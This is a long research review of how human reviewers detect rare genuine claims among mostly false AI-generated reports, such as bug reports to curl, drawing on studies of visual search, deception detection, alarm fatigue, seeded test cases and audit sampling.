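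In one version of the experiment, people saw the system's similarity score for each pair of faces. In another, they saw only "match" or "mismatch". They were equally accurate in both, but without the score they leaned further towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. People can therefore reject a machine's correct output even when they know the machine is reliable, and reviewers have far less reason to trust an AI system whose claims are mostly false.

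### Lies and the habit of belief

In the phishing and face-matching studies, the rare item was the harmful one, and people missed it by treating it as normal. When someone reviews AI claims, the rare item is a genuine finding, which they should believe. Research on lying has found that people tend to believe what others say, which could offset some of the strictness reviewers develop when genuine findings are rare.

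Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who judged statements as they heard them, without training or special aids. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. They therefore identified 47% of the lies, and their average accuracy was 54%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, so they could barely tell truths from lies. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine uses the term "truth bias" for the tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest.

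Because accuracy differs between truths and lies, overall accuracy depends on how many of each there are. Park and Levine expressed this in a simple formula, where t is the share of statements that are true:

overall accuracy = t × (accuracy on truths) + (1 − t) × (accuracy on lies)

With Bond and DePaulo's figures, accuracy would be about 60% if nine statements in ten were true and 48% if one in ten was. People disbelieve 39% of the true statements in both cases. Accuracy changes only because the mix of true and false statements changes, so the formula does not predict that people will disbelieve a larger share of truths when truths are rare.

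Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truthful statements, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched, with an average correlation of 0.61. We would expect a straight line if the proportion of truths people believe and the proportion of lies they believe each stay the same whatever the mix. If people had become much more suspicious as lies became more common, accuracy should have risen again when nearly everything was a lie.

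People in these experiments may not have known how many speakers were lying. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2015) told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful and asked them to judge each statement from moment to moment. The stated share affected their first impressions, but all three groups moved towards belief as each statement went on. In their final verdicts, people who expected mostly truths were biased towards belief. Expecting mostly lies reduced that bias but did not produce a bias towards disbelief.

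Reviewers with the same habit would miss fewer genuine claims and accept many more false ones than the visual search results suggest. But curl's maintainers rejected almost all of the false reports when genuine ones were rarest, whereas people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis believed about half of the lies.

This is probably because maintainers can test what they read. Levine notes that in everyday life, people usually discover lies afterwards, through a confession or contradictory evidence. A maintainer can often get evidence before deciding, by running the code. Truth bias is probably a greater risk when a claim takes a lot of work to check, such as the claim that a proof is new.

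### Alarms that are usually false

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to answer alarms less often or more slowly as more of them prove false. Alarms are like AI claims in that a machine signals that something needs attention and a person decides whether to act. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that false alarms often make up more than 95% of the alarms from systems that watch computer networks for intruders.

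Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% of those in intensive care and 1.0% of those on an ordinary ward were actionable. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms correctly described the patient's state, so most were correct but not actionable. Similarly, most of the OSS-Scanner reports that curl received described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

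The researchers then timed how long nurses who were out of the room took to answer potentially critical alarms. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
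|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses became slower to respond throughout. On the ward, the median response time did not rise steadily, but the slowest responses became much slower. Bonafide and colleagues cite an earlier study of adult orthopaedic patients that also found slower responses to the patients with the most alarms.

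The results fit the cry wolf effect but do not establish it. Nurses may have been slower because they were busier, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. The study also counted harmless alarms, so it cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share of all alarms. Very few alarms required urgent intervention, so the study could not show whether slower responses meant that nurses failed patients who needed help.

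Air traffic control provides evidence against the effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones or that controllers responded more slowly.

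Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves, whereas the nurses' phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor". Independent information may therefore protect people from the cry wolf effect. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers were less inclined to act on an alert. A maintainer can read the code, but she usually won't have been looking for the flaw before the report arrives, and some flaws are hard to see even afterwards.

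The other reason for caution is that more than half of these alerts were true, a far higher base rate than that of curl's reports in 2025 or the ward alarms. Some air traffic systems have much lower rates. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months to be false. The other two could have been genuine, but two alerts are far too few to estimate how often controllers miss a genuine one.

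Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. If a lack of response counts as evidence of a nuisance alert, the data can't show how many important alerts controllers wrongly ignored. Records of maintainers' verdicts have the same problem.

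### Long and plausible reports

A software maintainer has to read a report to learn what it claims, whereas a nurse can dismiss an alarm at a glance. Curl's maintainers complain that AI reports are too long even when the issue is simple. If each claim takes an hour to check, a reviewer spends nine hours on false claims for every genuine one at a base rate of 10%, and 99 hours at 1%.

Fatigue is hard to separate from the low-prevalence effect in a real queue, where genuine claims often become rarer because more false ones arrive. Reviewers then have more to read as well as less reason to expect a genuine finding, and either could raise the miss rate. Sawyer and Hancock gave every group 300 emails, and Weatherford and colleagues gave every group 140 pairs, so the amount of work stayed the same when targets were rarer. Fatigue might therefore make the miss rate in a real queue higher than these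 laboratory results suggest.

Invented detail can make false claims look more like genuine ones. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a made-up code location or attack condition can produce a misleading vulnerability report about harmless code. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers were no less likely to confirm reports involving AI than other reports. But among rejected reports, those of bugs discovered by AI were 14 percentage points more likely than non-AI reports to contain incorrect claims.

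If such detail makes genuine and false claims harder to tell apart, a reviewer who becomes stricter to compensate will miss more genuine ones. If she instead finds the detail convincing, she will accept more false ones.

There is some evidence that people find AI explanations convincing. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested people verifying AI-generated answers against a source document. Compared with having the document alone, explanations written by a language model made them faster but worse at noticing wrong answers, because they relied more on what the AI had said. Retrieved passages from the document also made checking faster, but without the same increase in reliance. A maintainer who has read dozens of polished false reports might instead start treating polish as a warning sign and wrongly reject some well-written genuine reports.

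Liu and colleagues also observe that AI-discovered bugs are often subtle or theoretical, and that maintainers leave many of these reports unconfirmed instead of rejecting them. In most laboratory tasks people must answer yes or no, but a maintainer can postpone the decision, perhaps indefinitely. A genuine report that stays open for a year does not count as a wrong rejection, even though the flaw is still in the software people use.

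The form of the report might therefore matter as much as its length. *AnyPoC* (2026) argues that AI bug-finding tools usually give reviewers written arguments when they need evidence, and that human checking limits how many bugs the tools can usefully find. If a report includes a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the claimed flaw, the reviewer can run it. This is less like judging whether a witness is honest, so the results on truth bias are less relevant.

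### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of genuine AI claims shown to expert reviewers and counted the genuine ones they missed, so the prediction that reviewers will miss a larger share as genuine claims become rarer rests on analogy. The face-matching studies are probably the closest parallel, because people judged one case at a time with no time limit. But they were comparing photographs, and could not run a test to settle whether the faces matched.

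In 2020, *Cry Wolf* noted that few quantitative experiments had measured how security analysts perform. It offered a set of real alarms, both true and false, from a university's network, and software for running such experiments. Researchers could use a similar design for AI claims if they had enough reports that had been independently shown to be true or false.

The nearest recent experiment, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), used an AI reviewer instead of human ones. A Claude model checked AI-written financial summaries, each giving three figures for each of three companies. The experimenters could set the share of errors and tell the reviewer what it was. Looking up a figure took 3 minutes, so checking all nine took 27 minutes, while each missed error added 10 hours. Checking everything was worthwhile once the stated error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When told the true rate, the AI reviewer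 checked more as errors became more common, but it did not follow the pattern that the paper's model predicted. *Counting the Bandages* makes no direct claim about how people would behave.

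## What helps reviewers catch rare genuine items?

Reviewers miss fewer rare targets when someone adds targets to what they see. Groups of reviewers can also miss fewer if someone pools their probability estimates and corrects the result. Most remedies make people more willing to say yes without making them better at telling targets from non-targets, so false acceptances tend to rise as misses fall. None of the experiments used written claims.

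Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, such as showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, or splitting each picture into two halves. A change of instructions did remove the effect. When researchers asked people to pick the object most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, people found rare targets as well as common ones. But people then pick an object in every picture, and when a later study asked them to decide whether that object was really a target, the effect came back.

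### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a more practical remedy, which Wolfe and his co-workers reported in 2007. People searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted this series with ten bursts of 40 extra bags each. Half the bags in each burst contained a weapon, and people learned after each bag whether they were right. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same.

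People received feedback only while weapons were common, and Caruso and colleagues explain that this led them to expect frequent weapons in the rest of the series. Announcing the rate may have less effect than feedback. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two studies in which telling people how likely a target was on each trial made no significant difference, because they relied on what they had experienced, though it describes the evidence as inconclusive.

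Bursts of frequent targets also work on professionals. The 125 newly trained airport screeners, and specialists who screen for cervical cancer, stayed more willing to report targets for a while after targets became rare again. Both groups also got better at telling targets from non-targets (d′), unlike participants in the 2007 experiment. Chen and Howe suggest this is because a burst can restore discrimination only in tasks where rarity had reduced it.

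It is unclear how often an organisation would need to repeat a burst. Chen and Howe estimated that its effect lasts for a few dozen images, but the carry-over between Wolfe's skin-lesion contests did not fade in this way. The 2007 schedule added a lot of work, since people searched 400 extra bags for every 1,000 real ones.

Other researchers have changed people's expectations by deceiving them. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and his co-workers told people they had missed targets in some displays that contained none. People became more lenient, meaning more willing to report a target, and found more of the rare ones. In a later mammogram task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too lenient. An employer who tried this would also be misinforming staff about their work.

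### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners receive. They get a message when they find a projected weapon, miss one, or raise an alarm on a bag without one. In the last case, somebody still has to check the bag because it could contain a real weapon.

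Airports use the system mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training. The system may also directly improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than screeners at airports without it, and found the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily study which settings work best.

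Becker and colleagues tested the same idea with 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T, and the students received no feedback on these displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback to a series of 250 raised the share of Ts that students found, and scattering the extra displays through the series worked as well as presenting them together. The task was easy, and in every condition students gave false alarms on less than 2.2% of displays without a T. That is encouraging, but it left too few false alarms for the researchers to measure d′ or the criterion.

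The extra targets helped only when they resembled the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Similarly, in the 2007 research, having a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find the guns that were in 1% of them.

An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people suggests that extra targets help mainly by teaching people where to look. With extra targets, the share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. A bug report already names the faulty code, so a reviewer of written claims may not get this part of the benefit, but could still become more lenient, as people did after the bursts.

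Feedback was not essential. In the last experiment, misses of the letter that was added more often fell from 29.5% to 21.1% when people with and without feedback were counted together. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because people who received it found more targets overall. However, their advantage was not significantly larger in the part of the experiment that included feedback, so some of it may have come from other differences between the two groups.

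### A field experiment with blood cells

Review managers can rarely change how many genuine items arrive, but they can choose which items reviewers get feedback on. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice matters. They asked 290 people to identify blast cells in contests on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images for small cash prizes.

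Two-thirds of the images in each contest simulated unlabelled work. Users received no feedback on these images, 20% of which were blasts in every condition. The remaining third had known answers and determined who won, and users received immediate feedback on them. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others, so they made up 20% of all images for the first group and 30% for the second. In half of the conditions, users answered yes or no. In the others, they gave the probability that the cell was a blast and were scored by a rule that rewards people for stating their true beliefs.

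On the images without feedback, users who had seen balanced feedback missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. The errors of this group were much more evenly split between the two kinds. Asking for probabilities made little difference to any one person's misses, but it helped when the researchers averaged the answers of nine people. With 20% blasts in the feedback images, the results were roughly as follows:

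| Feedback images 20% blasts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes-or-no answers or probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probabilities | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average of individually recalibrated probabilities | 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, the same average recalibrated again | 9% | 3% |

### Why recalibration helped groups and not individuals

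Recalibration corrects stated probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the cells labelled "70% likely" really are blasts. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the formula is

ln[q/(1 − q)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

The left side is the logarithm of the corrected odds. A positive β raises every estimate, a negative β lowers every estimate, and an α above 1 moves estimates away from 50%. If α is 1 and β is 0.69, the formula doubles the odds, so 40% becomes 57%. Epping and colleagues fitted α and β to each person's answers on the images with known answers, then applied them to that person's other answers.

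For individuals, recalibration raised misses to nearly 60%. Epping and colleagues warn that individual recalibration can overcorrect, and that it is unstable when each person has judged few images with known answers. But the result is also close to what signal detection theory predicts for someone who minimises errors. Miss and false alarm rates in the middle of the ranges in the table's first row imply a d′ of about 1.5. With that d′ and a base rate of 20%, the criterion that minimises errors produces 58% misses and 5% false alarms. Recalibration reduced total errors from about 175 to 140 per 1,000 images by changing the answer for many doubtful cells to "no", because most doubtful cells are harmless when blasts are rare.

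Averaging several people's probabilities has a different fault, which is that it doesn't combine their independent evidence. Suppose that 20% of cells are blasts and two people, using independent evidence, each give one cell a 40% chance of being a blast. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.67, from 1 to 4 to 2 to 3. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by 7.1, which raises the chance to 64%. The average is still 40%, so a cut-off of 50% would reject the cell.

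The nine-person averages understated the chance that some cells were blasts. About three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts, while none of those with the lowest averages were. Recalibration raised the averages for many blasts above 50% and left most harmless cells below it, so misses fell to 9% with few extra false alarms. This second correction used images with known answers, so it did not require the assumption that people judged independently.

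The 9% comes from both corrections together. Epping and colleagues did not recalibrate an average of the raw probabilities, which might have worked as well. They also did not recalibrate the yes-or-no votes. If cells with four "yes" votes out of nine are usually blasts, requiring fewer votes to call a cell a blast could achieve some of the same gain without asking anyone for a probability.

Biased verdicts can also bias software trained on them. Neural networks trained on the nine-person yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. An automatic pre-screen trained on reviewers' past rejections would probably reject many of the same genuine claims.

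### When a majority vote makes misses worse

Taking a majority vote is a common way to combine verdicts, but it can increase misses when targets are rare. Suppose three reviewers judge a genuine claim, each with an independent probability p of accepting it. The majority accepts it if all three do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). A single reviewer does better than the majority when

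p > p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Dividing by p and rearranging gives (1 − 2p)(1 − p) > 0, which holds when p is below one half. So if each reviewer misses more than half of the genuine claims, the majority will miss even more of them, and a larger group will do worse still:

| Misses by one reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 51% | 52% | 52% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% |

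In Epping and colleagues' reanalysis of Trueblood's earlier experiments with students, individuals missed 51.1% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and the miss rate rose as group size increased from one to seven. At 25% or 50% prevalence, larger groups missed fewer. The calculation predicts only a tiny increase when individuals miss 51%, so the practical lesson is that six extra reviewers provided no protection against misses. The danger is greater for difficult claims, where individual miss rates could be well above one half.

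Accepting a claim if any reviewer says yes reduces misses but lets through more false claims. If three independent reviewers each miss 51% of genuine claims, all three will miss the same one only 13% of the time. But if each accepts 5% of false claims, at least one reviewer will accept a given false claim 14% of the time. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same items, so the reduction in misses would be smaller.

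### A second reader or inserted test cases

Breast-screening services often have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Australian state of Victoria, if the two disagree, a third decides. Findings are mixed on how much a second reader helps when targets are rare. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's 2007 finding that two searchers together did no better than the better of the two alone. But Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment in which two people missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs who read at the same time in the same room were better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while those who read separately mainly became more willing to report a cancer.

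Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on test images, which are known to contain a target. If one person reads each image instead of two, each reader has half as many real images to read and can use the time saved on test images. In their study, a target was present in 4% of real images. Adding about 71 test images for every 100 real ones raises the overall share with a target to 44%. Readers knew about the test images and received feedback only on those.

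The first experiment used letters on a noisy background, and the second used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. Each compared the new arrangement with double reading, including the extra reviewers who checked positive or disputed findings. In both, the odds were about 9 to 1 that test cases increased the share of targets found. But in the second experiment, false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%. The odds that d′ was higher with test cases were about 3 to 1 in the first experiment and slightly below even in the second. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

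Most participants were students, and only seven pairs of first readers did the double reading in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in d′. It also compared test cases with double reading, not with a single unaided reader. The method could still be useful even if d′ is unchanged, because an organisation that considers misses very serious may want its reviewers to be more lenient. For breast screening, though, Chen and Howe judged a false alarm rate of 20% too high.

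### Computer-aided detection

Software can also act as the second reader, by marking places where it detects a possible cancer. Kunar tested this with students who each read 1,000 mammograms per condition, 10% of which had a cancer. The marks were deliberately imperfect. Of the mammograms with a cancer, 60% had a mark on it, 20% had a mark in the wrong place and 20% had no mark. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a mark.

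In one experiment, students either saw the marks at once or could ask for them after giving a first answer. When the marks were optional, students asked for them on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared at once (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In a second experiment, students always saw the marks after their first answer and then answered again. This cut misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms.

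The improvement came mainly from cases where the software had marked the wrong place. When the mark was correct, students missed more cancers if they saw it late, 11% compared with 6%. Kunar suggests that some may have stuck to their first answer. Students missed the most cancers when the software had marked nothing.

The experiments had no condition without marks, so they cannot show whether the software helped overall. Kunar reports that earlier clinical research had found that such software did little to improve cancer detection, but those systems were much older than today's AI models. If a reviewer uses a second AI tool to check claims, the results favour having her record her own verdict first and then showing her the tool's verdict every time.

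### Using these remedies in a queue of claims

A seeded claim is one that an organiser places in the queue already knowing whether it is true. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that nobody can give immediate feedback on real cases, because if the answer were already known, nobody would need a reviewer. Seeds solve this problem because the organiser knows the answer. Chen and Howe's readers became more lenient even though they knew about the test images, so an organiser can probably tell reviewers that the queue contains seeds.

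To raise the share of genuine claims from b to t, an organiser must add (t − b)/(1 − t) genuine seeds per submitted claim. Going from 5% to 20% takes 19 seeds per 100 claims, and going from 5% to 50% takes 90. Each report to curl took 1.5 to 12 person-hours to review in 2025, so at that rate 19 seeds would take roughly 30 to 230 person-hours. Reading all 100 claims a second time would take longer, but this estimate excludes the time needed to make the seeds.

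Suppose the seeds move a reviewer's criterion from 1.0 to 0.5, about the difference between the clinic and the laboratory in the planted-mammogram study. If her d′ is 2 and 50 of 1,000 real claims are genuine, she will find about 35 of them instead of 25, but she will also accept about 64 false claims instead of 22. She accepts more than four additional false claims for each additional genuine one she finds, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a genuine claim does more than four times as much harm as accepting a false one.

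If reviewers rated the probability that each claim is genuine, the organisation could choose a cut-off that explicitly trades misses against false acceptances. If a miss is K times as bad as a false acceptance, it should accept claims with a probability above 1/(1 + K), which is 10% when K is 9. The ratings first need recalibrating against claims known to be genuine or false. If half of those claims are genuine but only 5% of the real queue is, the corrected probabilities will be far too high unless someone subtracts 2.9 from their log-odds, which is the difference between the two base rates in log-odds. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of known items that matches real work to measure accuracy, and another, richer in genuine items, for feedback.

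A second reader should not see the first reader's verdict, and if the two disagree, the claim should go to a third person or to further testing instead of being rejected. Second reads of rejected claims also help estimate how many genuine ones the first reader missed. Two people who have worked through the same queue with few genuine claims may share the same strict standard, so it could help to choose a second reader who has recently seen a higher share of genuine ones. No experiment described here tested that arrangement.

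Seeds may be the hardest of the three remedies to apply to software. An airport can project an image of a gun into the X-ray of any bag, but a genuine vulnerability report needs a real flaw, and planting one in a program that people use would be reckless. Reusing old confirmed reports is safer, but an experienced maintainer may remember them and would have to test them on an old version of the program. Even airports struggle to make convincing fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible artefacts and implausible scenarios could make the projected images less effective. A reviewer who learns to recognise seeds by their style may become more lenient towards them but not towards other reports.

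Old confirmed reports also contain only the kinds of flaw that reviewers have accepted before, however well they are written. If extra targets mainly help people find similar ones, as in the experiment with Ts and Os, these seeds would help least with the unfamiliar flaws that reviewers are probably most likely to reject.

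## What does a falling base rate do to an audit budget?

If the base rate halves, reviewers spend twice as much time per genuine finding, or more if they also become stricter. A pre-screen can save most of that time, but it discards some genuine claims. The rarer genuine claims are, the more rejects someone must re-read to learn how many the pre-screen discarded. Delays can grow much faster than review time per finding, because waiting times rise steeply once claims arrive almost as fast as reviewers can handle them.

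### The cost of one genuine finding

A reviewer who spends t hours on each of N claims spends N × t hours in total. She finds N × b × h genuine claims, where b is the base rate and h is the share of genuine claims that she accepts. Dividing hours by findings gives

cost per genuine finding = t / (b × h)

N cancels out, so the review time per finding depends on the mix of claims, not their number. Stenberg estimated that each report to curl took 1.5 to 12 person-hours in 2025. The table applies those times to three base rates, first for a reviewer who misses nothing and then for one with a d′ of 2 who sets her criterion to minimize errors.

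| Base rate | False claims per genuine one | Person-hours per finding, no misses | Person-hours per finding, fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 10–80 | 18–145 |
| 5% | 19 | 30–240 | 94–750 |
| 1% | 99 | 150–1,200 | 1,540–12,300 |

When the base rate falls from 15% to 5%, the cost triples for the first reviewer but rises more than fivefold for the second, who also misses a larger share of the genuine findings. Real reviewers are probably closer to the first, because people who classified blood cells with feedback moved only a quarter to a third of the way to the error-minimising criterion. For a reviewer who moved a third of the way, the cost would rise about 3.3-fold.

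Review hours per finding and total review hours can move in opposite directions. Between 2025 and April 2026, curl's base rate tripled and its reports came in twice as fast. If each report took as long to review as before, the team spent a third as many hours per vulnerability found but needed twice as many hours in total.

The formula also gives a break-even point. If a project would give up 100 hours of other work to learn of a typical flaw, and each report takes three hours to review, reading the whole queue is worthwhile only if at least 3% of reports are genuine. Below that, the project needs some way to choose which reports to read.

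*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such a choice for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. State agencies want to correct payment errors before they issue benefits, but lack the staff to check every case fully. In the simulation, an AI flag takes 5 minutes to review, 80% of flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of the real ones. Each correction therefore takes an average of 5 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes. Without flags, a reviewer spends 10 minutes on one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it. If one part in ten contains an error, a correction takes an average of 200 minutes.

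Overall, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. That result depends on the assumed 80%, because Chohlas-Wood simulated the flags instead of running an AI system on real cases. If only one flag in ten were real, each correction would take about an hour. The simulated AI also can't flag errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

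### What a pre-screen saves and loses

An automatic pre-screen can raise the base rate among the claims that reach a reviewer. If it passes 90% of genuine claims and 10% of false ones, then from 1,000 claims at a base rate of 5%, it passes 45 of the 50 genuine claims and 95 of the 950 false ones. The reviewer gets 140 claims, 32% of them genuine, and never sees the other five genuine claims.

| Base rate before | Claims that reach the reviewer | Base rate after | Genuine claims lost | Share of discarded claims that are genuine |
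|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 220 | 61% | 15 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 1 | 0.1% |

At a 5% base rate, the pre-screen cuts review time by 86%. If each review takes as long as curl's and reviewers miss no further genuine claims, each genuine finding takes about 5 to 37 person-hours instead of 30 to 240. Recovering the five genuine claims that the pre-screen discarded would mean reviewing all 860 discarded claims, or 172 reviews per recovered finding. That would take about 260 to 2,060 person-hours per finding. Few projects would spend that long to find a minor flaw, but some might for a severe one.

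The pre-screen could also increase the number of genuine claims that the reviewer finds. At a base rate of 5%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who used the error-minimising criterion would find only 16 of the 50 genuine claims. At 32%, that criterion would be more lenient, and she would find 33 of the 45 that pass the pre-screen. If she moved only a third of the way from a neutral criterion to the error-minimising one in each case, she would find about 35 without the pre-screen and 36 with it, because her greater leniency would roughly offset the loss of five genuine claims.

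This calculation assumes that her d′ stays the same. It may well fall, because a pre-screen removes the crudest false claims and leaves the plausible ones, which are harder to tell from genuine findings.

### Re-reading a sample of rejects

An organisation can estimate its losses by having someone re-read a random sample of rejected claims. Lawyers do something similar when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines "elusion" as the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile. Multiplying the equivalent share by the number of rejected claims gives the number of genuine claims lost, and then

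miss rate = genuine claims lost / (genuine claims lost + genuine claims found)

With 100,000 claims at a base rate of 5%, the same pre-screen leaves 86,000 rejects, of which 500 are genuine. If the reviewer finds all 4,500 genuine claims that get through, the true miss rate is 10%. A sample of 2,399 rejects, a common size in legal work, has a nominal margin of error of two percentage points. It would contain about 14 genuine claims and take at least 3,600 person-hours to re-read at curl's pace. An auditor who found 14 could conclude only that the miss rate was probably between 6% and 16%.

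The two-point margin applies to the share of rejects that are genuine, not to the miss rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that when samples of 385 or even 2,400 are used to estimate how many relevant documents a search has found, the margin of error is several times larger than people assume. In this example, a sample of 385 would have about a one in ten chance of containing no genuine claims.

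A sample with no genuine claims still puts an upper limit on the share of rejects that are genuine. If that share is p, the probability of finding no genuine claims in n random re-reads is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. By this "rule of three", an auditor who re-reads 300 rejects without finding a genuine claim can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are genuine.

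That bound becomes less useful as genuine claims become rarer. In the 5% example, 1% of the rejects is 860 claims, so the miss rate could still be as high as 16%. At a base rate of 1%, the pre-screen leaves 89,200 rejects and passes only 900 genuine claims. One per cent of the rejects is then 892 claims, so the pre-screen might have discarded half of everything genuine. To show that the miss rate is below 20%, the auditor needs the following number of re-reads without finding a genuine claim:

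| Base rate | Genuine claims found | Rejects | Re-reads needed | Person-hours at curl's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13,500 | 78,000 | 70 | 105–840 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 86,000 | 230 | 345–2,760 |
| 1% | 900 | 89,200 | 1,190 | 1,785–14,280 |

These numbers are minimums, because the auditor has to read more if the sample contains a genuine claim. At a base rate of 5%, a sample of 230 would contain at least one about three-quarters of the time.

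The auditor may also miss genuine claims, because they make up only 0.6% of what she reads. If she overlooks half of them, 300 re-reads without a find show only that the share of genuine claims is below 2%. Adding known genuine claims to the sample would give an estimate of how many she overlooks.

A team may also want to estimate the total number of genuine claims so that it knows when to stop reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) notes that even a slight overestimate can eliminate all the savings from stopping early. If a pile contains 50 genuine claims, the estimate is 53 and the team plans to stop at 95% of the estimate, it will need to find 51. That is one more than the pile contains, so the team will read all of it.

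### Where two checkers disagree

A random sample of rejects consists mostly of claims the pre-screen was right to reject, but a second automatic checker can point the auditor to more doubtful cases. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this helps, although the study looked for errors among accepted claims instead of genuine claims among rejects.

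One AI model answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a second checked each factual claim in the answers against passages from European guidelines. The first model then judged 300 of the claims that the second had accepted, and disputed 11 of them. A practising internist reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289 without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed ones (2.2%). The samples are small, so the true rates could be from 10% to 57% for disputed claims and from 0.6% to 8% for undisputed ones, but these ranges don't overlap.

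The overall error rate has to give each group its proper weight:

(11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2% = 3.2%

Dividing the five errors by the 100 claims reviewed would give an error rate of 5%, which is too high because disputed claims made up 11% of the sample but less than 4% of the accepted claims. Masimov and colleagues describe the overstatement as roughly threefold, but 5% is only about 1.6 times the 3.2% error rate.

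The internist found one error for every four disputed claims and one for every 45 undisputed ones, so an auditor who wants to find errors should start with the disputed claims. But these rates imply three errors among the 11 disputed claims and six or seven among the other 289, so an auditor who read only the disputed claims would probably miss about two-thirds of the errors and could not estimate how many they had missed.

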